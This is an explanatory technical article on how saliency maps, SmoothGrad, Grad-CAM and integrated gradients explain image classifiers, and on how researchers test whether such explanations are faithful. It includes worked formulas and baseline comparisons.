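# Saliency maps, sanity checks and concept activation vectors at Google Brain: how to test an explanation of an image classifier

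## Image classifiers, saliency maps and why a map is hard to check

A saliency map is a picture that gives each pixel of an image a number, meant to show how much that pixel mattered to a model's answer. Researchers use these maps to explain image classifiers, programs that sort photographs into categories such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at Google Brain, then Google's deep learning research team, worked with colleagues elsewhere in Google and at universities on ways to explain classifiers and to test the explanations. Their best-known result, from 2018, was that some popular methods produce much the same map whether or not the classifier has learned anything. The work is part of interpretability, a branch of machine learning which aims to explain what a model does in terms a person can follow.

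### What a classifier computes

A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high takes 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. A classifier turns that list into one score per category. To build a classifier, engineers collect images that people have already labelled, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The usual training set is a part of ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web. That part has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023).

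The classifiers in question are neural networks, which work in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds constants (the biases) and applies a simple non-linear function to each result before the next layer takes over. In most image networks that function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. In the notation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a network with three layers is

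f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where x is the image, W and b are the weights and biases of each layer, and φ is the non-linear function. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one image is that layer's activation. In a convolutional network, the standard type for images in these years, the early layers apply the same small filters at every position in the picture.

Convolutional networks took over image recognition after one won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. According to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), engineers still had little insight into how such networks did so well, so they had to design better ones by trial and error.

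The last layer produces the logits, one raw score per category, and the classifier picks the category with the highest logit. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Many explanation methods use the logit rather than the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave the reason: a category's probability can rise simply because other categories' logits have fallen. For example, if two categories have logits of 3 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.88. If the second logit falls to −1, the first category's probability rises to 0.98, although its logit is still 3.

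### A model whose weights are its explanation

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, use about the smallest example there could be, a model with two inputs and two weights:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A linear classifier for two-pixel images might have weights 2 and 1. A small increase in the first pixel's brightness raises the score by twice that increase, while an increase in the second pixel's brightness raises the score by an equal amount. These two rates, (2, 1), are the gradient, the list of derivatives of the score with respect to each input. For this model the gradient equals the weights for every image, so it is a complete explanation, and changing the weights changes it.

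Adding a bias of −10 and a single ReLU makes the score max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 10). For pixel values 1 and 5, the sum inside the brackets is −3, so the score is zero. A small change to either pixel leaves it there, and the gradient is (0, 0). For pixel values 4 and 5, the sum is 3 and the gradient is (2, 1) again. The explanation therefore depends on the image as well as the weights. A real network has many ReLUs, so nobody can get an explanation from its weights alone. The computer must compute the gradient separately for each image, in one pass from the score back through the layers.

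Simonyan and colleagues, then at Oxford, justified the resulting picture by treating the network as approximately linear near the given image, with the gradient as its weights. The gradient's largest entries then mark the pixels that need to change least to move the score most. A saliency map is the gradient's entries arranged in the shape of the image.

Even in the two-pixel model, people can disagree about what "mattered" means. With pixel values 1 and 5 and no ReLU, the score is 7, of which the first pixel contributes 2 and the second 5. The second pixel contributes more, but the first has the larger gradient, so a small change to it would affect the score more. Neither ranking is wrong, because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues point out that the problem grows with the number of inputs. A method has to divide a single prediction among all the features, infinitely many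 divisions add up to that prediction, and "importance" has no rigorous definition that would pick one of them.

### Who wants a map

Engineers want saliency maps to help them find bugs. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes a training set in which every bird appears against a blue sky. A network trained on it can learn that blue sky means bird. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the object itself. Such a network does well on test photographs from the same source but may fail on a bird in a hedge. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A trustworthy map would highlight the sky or the snow, and the engineer could fix the data before anyone relied on the model.

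Saliency maps might similarly help doctors. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) imagine a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan, and a map that shows the doctor which part of the scan led to the recommendation, so that the doctor can allow for the model's weaknesses. Medical researchers have widely adopted this idea. For example, *BrainFusionNet*, a brain tumour classifier intended as a second reader for radiologists, comes with maps made with Grad-CAM, a method that weights the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer by their gradients. Its developers compared the maps with tumour outlines, found a mean overlap score of 0.8169 (1 would be a perfect match), and treated the agreement as evidence that the model relies on the correct anatomy. That is a large inference, because a map can match the anatomy without accurately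 showing what the model used.

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest mean score of the explanation types they tried. One complaint was that a map shows which part of the image the model uses but not how confident the model is.

Auditors and regulators have a different reason for wanting explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observe that a test suite cannot cover some requirements, because nobody can list every situation in which a semi-autonomous car might fail or every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. People therefore ask for the system's reasons instead and judge whether they are sound. Doshi-Velez and Kim also had in mind a European Union regulation, due in 2018, which they read as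 creating a right to explanation. These uses all depend on the explanation matching what the system does, and an auditor who approves a plausible but wrong explanation is worse off than one who has none.

### Why looking at the map is not enough

Suppose a saliency map for a photograph of a bird highlights the sky. The network may have learned to rely on the sky, in which case the map is right and the network has a bug. Or the network may rely on the bird, and the method has highlighted the wrong pixels. A map that highlighted the bird would satisfy most viewers, but a method that merely traced outlines would produce such a map even if the network relied on the sky.

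Telling these cases apart requires independent knowledge of what the network relied on. Researchers call this ground truth, and they do not have it for ordinary networks on ordinary photographs. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) write in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* that ground truth would require full transparency about how the model reaches a decision, which is the problem the maps were meant to solve. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) add in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. Engineers can print out every weight, but they have no agreed way to get from millions of weights to a statement about pixels.

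Sundararajan and colleagues had already run into this problem when they looked for a way to evaluate their own method, integrated gradients. They considered altering the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the score dropped, but the altered image looks unnatural, and the score may drop only because the network never saw anything like it in training. They also considered measuring how much of the map falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but the surroundings may contribute to the answer too, as the leaf under a cabbage butterfly seems to have done in one of their examples. They couldn't think of an experiment that would distinguish the model's errors from the method's, or either from the effects of altering the image, so they argued for their method from axioms instead of measurements.

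It is just as hard to tell whether a map that looks bad is wrong. Raw gradient maps are often speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the image. In *SmoothGrad*, a paper on reducing the speckle, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) allow that these pixels might be central to the network's decision. The speckle might also mean that the gradient is a poor measure of importance. They had no ground truth to settle the question, so they inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged the maps partly by whether the highlights fell on the object.

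Judging saliency maps by eye favours those that fit what the viewer already believes. Doshi-Velez and Kim had complained that most evaluation of interpretability came down to "you'll know it when you see it". Adebayo and colleagues illustrated the problem with an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no classifier or training data, so it cannot explain a classifier's answer. Yet its output closely resembles some saliency maps and often marks the features a person would expect the classifier to use, so a viewer can mistake it for an explanation. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, conclude more generally that an explanation can make sense to people without being correct.

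A good-looking map may not be faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines faithfulness as whether an attribution, the number assigned to each input feature, reflects what the model does rather than what a person would do with the same input. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that if a model relies on an object's surroundings, a map that sits neatly on the object is unfaithful, and a faithful map looks badly placed because it highlights the surroundings.

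Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found further evidence of this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, which compared seven kinds of map on a breast MRI classifier. In malignant cases, most of the methods designed to explain one particular diagnosis marked the lesion, but they differed substantially in how fast the model's confidence fell when the highest-ranked patches were masked first. Two methods with similar results on that masking test gave noticeably different maps for patients with no lesion. The classifier was only moderately accurate, at 57% over three classes, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to stronger models. The gap between marking the lesion and doing well on the masking test is harder to dismiss, because a faithful map should reflect a weak model as accurately as a strong one. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review, advises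 clinicians to treat such maps as decision support and not as proof that a model is safe.

There is no settled way to measure faithfulness, even once it is defined. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how published measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a developer or auditor has to choose a measure before choosing an explanation.

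Even a perfectly faithful map would leave some questions open, because it covers only one picture. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two cat photographs, where the ears are brighter in one map than in the other. To judge how important ears are to the category "cat", the viewer has to go through many pictures and form an impression, with no way to ask about ears directly.

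### The researchers and the order of the tests

The Google researchers partly worked around the missing ground truth by making changes whose effect on a good explanation they could predict, then checking whether the explanation changed that way. For example, a map that is supposed to show what a network has learned should look different after someone erases everything the network learned.

Been Kim co-wrote nearly all of these papers, and Google Research's *Been Kim* page described her as a research scientist at Brain. Pieter-Jan Kindermans, Sara Hooker and Julius Adebayo wrote their 2017 paper at Brain, as part of its residency programme, with two other Brain researchers and three from TU Berlin. Adebayo, who used an MIT address, did the 2018 work on sanity checks during the Google AI Residency. The affiliations listed on that paper are Google Brain and the University of California, Berkeley.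 The 2018 benchmark by Hooker and colleagues and the 2019 one by Yang and Kim came entirely from Brain. By 2020, the affiliations on the debugging paper were MIT, Stanford and Google AI. Two of the tested methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, came from researchers who gave their affiliation only as "Google Inc.", so calling them Brain inventions is imprecise.

Brain merged with its sister laboratory, DeepMind, to form Google DeepMind, which announced the merger on 20 April 2023 (Google DeepMind, 2023). Kim lists her later post there as senior staff research scientist.

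Someone who has an explanation in hand and wants to know how far to believe it can take the tests in the following order.

1. Make the map, and settle what its numbers measure. Is each one the effect of a small change, an average over noisy copies of the image, or a share of the difference from some reference image?
2. Randomize the network's weights, then train a network on shuffled labels. Does the map depend on anything the network learned?
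3. Shift the input in a way that the network exactly cancels. Does the map stay the same when nothing has changed in the network's answer?
4. Plant a known answer in the training data. Does the map give more weight to a feature when the experimenter has made that feature matter more?
5. Delete the pixels that the map ranks highest and retrain. Does accuracy fall further than it does after deleting pixels at random?
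6. Ask about a concept, such as stripes, in place of pixels. Does the score for "zebra" depend on it, and would a meaningless collection of images have done as well?
7. Give the explanation to people with a job to do. Can they pick out a defective model with its help?
8. Carry the random comparison over to language models. Do the features that researchers find inside them beat a random baseline?

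## Making a saliency map from gradients and smoothing it

A gradient map takes one backward pass through the network, but making the picture also requires several choices. Different choices can produce pictures that suggest different explanations for the same network and photograph.

### From a class score to a picture

The procedure starts with a category and a score for it. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit, which does not depend on the other categories, so a pixel can stand out in the map even if it does not help distinguish one category from another. If brightening one pixel adds 2 to every logit, the derivative is large but the softmax probabilities stay the same, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues show in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016). In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (2019), Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues explained the softmax probability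 instead, because they wanted to know why the network had assigned one label rather than the others.

The computer then differentiates the chosen score S with respect to the image x:

M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, but the map shows only one number. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest of the three, while Shrikumar and colleagues added the three channels. If the derivatives for red, green and blue are 3, −3 and 0.5, the first rule gives 3 and a signed sum gives 0.5, so the pixel is bright in one map and nearly black in the other. Both numbers are correct, because a shift from green to red would change the score a lot, but brightening all three colours together would hardly change it.

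A saliency map can show signed derivatives or their absolute values. A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel would raise the score, and a negative one means that brightening it would lower the score. Smilkov and colleagues found the signs useful for handwritten digits that are always white, where a positive gradient is evidence for the digit. On ImageNet photographs, they got clearer maps from absolute values. They suggest that the sign in these photographs depends on the background, since a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, though both are evidence of a ball.

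Taking absolute values also hides evidence against the category. Sundararajan and colleagues found that negative values usually sit beside positive ones along an edge and only add clutter, but that occasionally an entire feature counts against the predicted label. They advise showing experts both signs first and dropping the negative values only if they are redundant. They also warn that without signs, the maps of two very different networks can look alike.

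A few pixels usually have much higher values than the rest, which can make the others too dark to see when the map is displayed. Sundararajan and colleagues measured this effect on a photograph of a fireboat, using integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a line from a black image to the real one. They first made brightness proportional to attribution, with the top pixel at 255, the maximum. Only about 500 of the image's million or so pixels were visible, and they held 7.7% of the total attribution. The picture showed some water jets on the left, but not the jets on the right or the structure of the boat. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had used only a few jets of water.

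The usual remedy is to cap the values at the 99th percentile, which brightens the dimmer pixels but gives the top 1% the same brightness, so viewers can't tell those apart. In the fireboat map, the pixels needed to show 75% of the attribution included some with only a twenty-fifth of the top value. These had a brightness of about 10 on the screen and looked black. Capping raised them to about 50, which is visible.

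Five ophthalmologists compared two displays of the same attributions for a network that grades diabetic eye disease. Across 87 retinal images, they preferred the uncapped display by about two to one over one with more coverage, which capped values at the 95th percentile and set those below the 30th to zero. The uncapped display more often missed important features, while the capped one more often highlighted features the doctors thought irrelevant. But an engineer may need to see those irrelevant features. In one image, the capped display highlighted a notch that is not a sign of disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that some makes of camera had produced more images of certain grades, and that the network had learned to use the notch. Hiding the notch would have made the display look better to a doctor, but it would also have hidden a possible bug.

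The way a saliency map is drawn also affects how people judge it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines or plain masks, with 30 people for each style. For every photograph, participants saw nine versions with different cut-offs and picked any that captured the object. When a map overlapped the object well, participants approved more of the heatmaps and contours than of the masks. One map of a polar bear got six approvals as a heatmap and three as a mask, apparently because the viewer of the heatmap discounted its dimmer regions.

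### Other maps that use the gradient

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel:

attribution of pixel i = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

In the two-pixel model with weights 2 and 1 and pixel values 1 and 5, multiplying the gradient by the input gives 2 and 5, the pixels' contributions to the score of 7. For a real network, the product is only an approximation, which Shrikumar and colleagues describe as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. A feature can also matter a lot overall but have a tiny gradient at the image in question, a problem that integrated gradients is designed to address.

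Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the map sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white in the input can produce an edge in the product even if the gradient map has none. Worse, a pixel with a value of zero always gets an attribution of zero. If zero stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognizes the ball correctly. The colour that disappears depends on the image encoding. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, trained their network on images centred on zero, so a mid-toned ball would disappear instead.

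Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Let z be the number that went into a ReLU on the way forward, and R the signal that comes back to it from the layer above. The two rules are

ordinary gradient: pass R back if z > 0, otherwise 0

guided backpropagation: pass R back if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

If z is 3 and R is −2, the ordinary gradient passes on −2, while guided backpropagation passes on 0, so its result is no longer the derivative of anything the network computes. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which introduced the method, acknowledges that it does not produce a true gradient and recommends it for its cleaner, sharper pictures. Wang and colleagues add that it cannot identify features that count against a category.

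It also has trouble telling categories apart. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the guided backpropagation maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were almost the same, as Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues showed in *Grad-CAM* (2016). Their own method works at the last convolutional layer, which they expected to offer the best compromise between recognizing object parts and keeping track of where they are. The layer produces a set of feature maps, small grids that record how strongly each learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid Aₖ to get a weight, then adds up the weighted grids:

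αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Here Z is the number of positions in the grid. The final ReLU removes negative totals, which probably belong to other categories. Without it, the map sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object. In the VGG network the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224-pixel image. The smooth blobs in a typical Grad-CAM picture come from enlarging this grid.

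Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged grid, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. For "tiger cat", the product shows stripes and pointed ears only on the cat. But nearly all the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which hardly changes with the category. The 14-by-14 grid locates the cat but is too coarse to show that the stripes mattered more than the fur between them.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM partly by drawing a box around the largest highlighted region and comparing it with the object's true position. Grad-CAM's error rate on ImageNet was 56.51%, compared with 61.12% for gradient maps. This is good evidence that Grad-CAM finds objects, but not that its maps are faithful to the model.

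### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad grew out of an observation about the speckle in gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues gradually added a small amount of random noise to a photograph and tracked one pixel's derivatives for red, green and blue. A person could not tell the last image from the first, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the pixel's derivatives varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

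A one-dimensional case shows why this matters. Imagine a score that rises by 3 over one tiny step in brightness, falls by 2 over the next, and keeps repeating the pattern. The slope is 3 or −2 depending on exactly where one measures it, while the trend is a rise of 0.5 per step. Smilkov and colleagues argued that a local average of this kind says more than the gradient at any single point. To estimate it, they add fresh random noise to n copies of the image, compute a gradient map for each, and take the mean:

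M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + gₖ)

Each gₖ is noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In tests on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, the best balance between a clean map and a recognizable object came with σ at 10% to 20% of the pixel range, or about 25 to 51 for pixel values from 0 to 255. The ideal level varied from image to image. More samples made the map smoother, with little visible gain beyond 50. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses similar settings, with noise of 5% to 20% and about 50 samples.

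Noise of 10% to 20% is visible as grain and is much larger than the invisible change in the original demonstration. That demonstration gives a reason to average over some neighbourhood of the image, but it doesn't show that the neighbourhood should be this wide. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, cites later findings that SmoothGrad maps can change drastically with the noise level and that the noisy copies are unlike anything the network saw in training.

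Smilkov and colleagues chose the noise level by eye because, they wrote, "quantitative evaluation of a map remains an unsolved problem". One of their two criteria was visual coherence, meaning whether the highlights fell on the object. SmoothGrad consistently did better on this criterion than plain gradients or integrated gradients in the 200 images they inspected. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on uniform backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most.

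The other criterion was whether the maps distinguished two objects in the same picture. If a picture shows a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should concentrate on the monkey. They scaled the maps for the two categories to the same range and subtracted one from the other. SmoothGrad separated the objects best in their examples, and guided backpropagation seemed the weakest. This test is harder to pass by accident, because a method that only traces outlines gives the same map for both objects.

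The explanation for the speckle was also a conjecture. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that averaging might sharpen the maps for another reason, such as noise affecting some textures differently from others.

### What smoothing does to faithfulness

The derivative of an average equals the average of the derivatives. With enough samples, SmoothGrad therefore gives the exact gradient of a blurred model, whose score for each image is the mean score of noisy copies of that image. Averaging the absolute values or squares of the gradients does not give the blurred model's gradient. In the zigzag example, the signed slopes average 0.5, which is the trend, but their magnitudes average 2.5. Even the signed version is accurate only for the blurred model, so its faithfulness to the real model depends on how much the two differ.

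Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tried to measure the difference. They scored each map by how much fine-grained variation it contains, and called the change from the plain gradient map's score the "explanation gap". On a small convolutional network, the plain gradient scored 0.390 and SmoothGrad 0.286, a gap of 0.104. The gaps for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation were similar, at 0.097 and 0.090. The effect of smoothing evidently depends on the network, since on ResNet-50, a larger network trained on ImageNet, SmoothGrad's gap was 0.017, while Grad-CAM's was 0.130.

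They also trained the small network with a smoother function in place of the ReLU, and the plain gradient's score fell from 0.390 to 0.202 without any averaging of maps. This suggests that much of the speckle reflects sharp changes in the network's output rather than an error in computing the explanation. The gap is a rough measure of faithfulness because it compares only the amount of fine detail. A map could mark the wrong pixels and still have a small gap.

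Ye and Farnia (2024) found in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* that smoothing also has a benefit, because it makes a map depend less on which images the network was trained on. They trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and mapped the same test photograph with each. The SmoothGrad maps agreed much more closely than the plain gradient maps. They also proved that as σ grows, the upper limit on the distance between the smoothed map and the original rises in proportion, while the upper limit on the effect of changing one training image falls. They conclude that an engineer who wants to know why one network made one mistake should smooth less, and that a scientist who uses networks to learn about a disease should smooth more, since the findings should not depend on which patients were in the training set.

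Both papers treat the plain gradient as the standard of faithfulness, a standard that SmoothGrad's inventors questioned. If the gradient at a single point is mostly an accident of where one measures it, a smoothed map loses nothing by differing from it. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) similarly suggests that meaningful directions may emerge more clearly from local averages. The disagreement is about whether the map should explain the score at exactly this image or the score's behaviour over a range of similar images. For debugging a single error, explaining the score at that image seems the better aim, and heavy smoothing then makes the map less faithful.

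Stability is not a sign of faithfulness either. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a test on 184 images in which slight noise changed the pixel rankings almost arbitrarily in maps from three gradient methods. The control maps had a perfect stability score because they were the same for every image.

Another approach is to smooth the network during training instead of smoothing the explanation. Smilkov and colleagues had found that training on noisy images made maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad worked best. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) starts from adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. Adversarial training concentrated the saliency maps on fewer pixels but could make them less stable in some respects. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training restored the stability and largely preserved faithfulness.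 The resulting saliency map explains the network that people will use, but an engineer with a finished network would have to train a new one to get it.

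## Integrated gradients, the choice of baseline and the limits of axioms

When a network already gives an image a high score for "fire engine", making the red pixels slightly redder hardly changes that score. The gradient for those pixels is then close to zero, even if the network could not have classified the image correctly without them. Researchers call this saturation. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, demonstrated it on Inception v4, an ImageNet classifier, with a series of images that changed gradually from a baseline image to a photograph. The score for the correct category rose early in the series and then levelled off, so the gradient at the photograph was measured where the score was nearly flat. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the photograph, as SmoothGrad does, may not help if the score is nearly flat around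 those copies too.

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. They had found no experiment that could distinguish a bad model from a bad explanation method, so they listed properties that any method should have, called them axioms, and looked for a method that satisfied them all. They hoped to rule out errors that come from the method itself, but this can work only for the kinds of error that the axioms cover.

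### The axioms

The axioms refer to a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of features. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people assign blame in a similar way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The main axioms are:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and get different scores, that feature has a non-zero attribution. A companion axiom, often called dummy, gives zero to any feature that never affects the score.
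- Implementation invariance: two networks that produce the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their layers are arranged.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the score, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

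Gradients fail the sensitivity axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The score equals x from x = 0 to x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the score by 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0. Guided backpropagation fails in the same way because it sends nothing back through a ReLU that is off at the input.

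DeepLIFT, a method from Shrikumar's group, avoids this problem by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. But it breaks implementation invariance, as these two networks show:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), both output 1. DeepLIFT's attributions are 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g, while integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Training might produce either network depending on the starting weights, so the difference in DeepLIFT's attributions doesn't reflect a difference in how the model behaves.

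### Adding up gradients along a line

Integrated gradients collects gradients all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, with values in between giving blends of the two. In the one-ReLU example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance between baseline and input, which is 2, gives an attribution of 1, equal to the whole change in the score.

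Completeness follows from the chain rule. As α increases, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of each gradient times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and integrating each feature's term separately gives its attribution. The derivatives must exist along nearly all of the line, and this can fail even for simple functions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂), whose partial derivatives are undefined everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients do not exist for that baseline and input.

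In practice, the computer replaces the integral with an average over m points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calls usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct value, F(x) − F(x′), although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking this sum for every map. If the gap is too large, m is too small. In the one-ReLU example, five points give 0.8 instead of 1, and 25 points give 0.96. A method that credited the wrong pixels could also produce the right sum, so passing the check shows only that the arithmetic is accurate.

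The method has helped researchers find at least one real fault. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, several atoms had identical attributions despite being bonded to different atoms. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms and so could not tell those atoms apart. This is better evidence for the method than a plausible picture, because they could confirm the fault without the attributions.

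### Is the straight line the only choice?

Other routes from the baseline to the input also satisfy completeness, because the total change in score depends only on the two ends, but they can divide that total differently between the features. For example, the score might be min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight line between them, where x₁ is the smaller value. Only x₁ affects the score along that line, so it gets the whole change of 1.

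The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages each feature's effect on the score over every order. If x₁ switches first, the score stays at 0 until x₂ switches, so x₂ gets the credit. In the other order x₁ gets it, so each gets half on average. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They also had practical objections. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, many of them on mixtures of baseline and input unlike anything in the training data.

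They justified the straight line with a uniqueness theorem that rested on two claims, both of which turned out to be false as stated. The first was that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together. The second was that the straight line is the only single path that respects symmetry.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the problem with path methods to a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman on sharing costs. In Friedman's setting, extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. A classifier's score can fall as a pixel gets brighter, so the theorem does not apply to classifiers. Their counterexample was a route that doubles back. They repaired the result by adding an axiom that no feature may get a negative attribution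 if the score never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. Any method that satisfies the enlarged set of axioms is then an average over routes that never double back. This holds for smooth models and, under further conditions, for ReLU networks. The Shapley value is also such an average, so these axioms do not single out integrated gradients.

Lerma and Lucas, in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021), disproved the claim that only the straight path satisfies the symmetry axiom. The axiom applies only when two features have equal values, so a path can be straight in those cases and bend in all others. They called their counterexample artificial and saw no reason to give up the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the claim by also requiring that attributions stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among single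 paths that never double back, only the straight line satisfies both this requirement and symmetry.

They also found other sets of axioms that lead to integrated gradients. One set specifies how to share credit for a product. If the score is x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂, both features are 2 and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101, while the Shapley value gives it half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the unequal split fairer, but they think it unlikely that any one method is best for every purpose. The repaired theorems show which method to use if one wants certain properties, but they don't determine which baseline to choose.

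### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline can change the attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of a model that multiplies its two inputs, with an input of (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it, because only that feature changes. Both attributions are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines.

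Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero, so that the attributions account for the score itself, and that contains no signal. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly to give it an "elephant" score of zero, but a map made with that baseline could show traces of the altered microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions, and they preferred black because it can give cleaner edges.

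A black baseline hides dark objects because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for a black pixel. Gradient times input has the same problem when zero stands for black. In Sturmfels and colleagues' map of a killer whale, the black parts of the animal did not stand out. Lundstrom and colleagues make the same point about a blackbird. A baseline of any other single colour hides objects of that colour, so a white baseline would hide a polar bear. The problem can also occur with medical records, where a baseline of zero gives no importance to a blood sugar reading of zero, even though that level would be fatal.

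Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives, each with a drawback of its own.

| Baseline | How to make it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Replace each pixel with the allowed value furthest from it | The result still contains a lot of information about the photograph |
| Blurred | Blur the photograph | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit |
| Uniform noise | Pick each pixel at random from the full range | Some pixels match the photograph by chance and drop out of the map |
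| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the photograph | Chance matches occur here too |

Averaging the maps from many random baselines removes most of the gaps that appear by chance. Some researchers draw the baselines from the training images, arguing that a plain black or white picture is unlike anything the network has learned from. But the engineer then has to choose a set of baselines instead of one, and Sturmfels and colleagues wonder whether this only postpones the problem.

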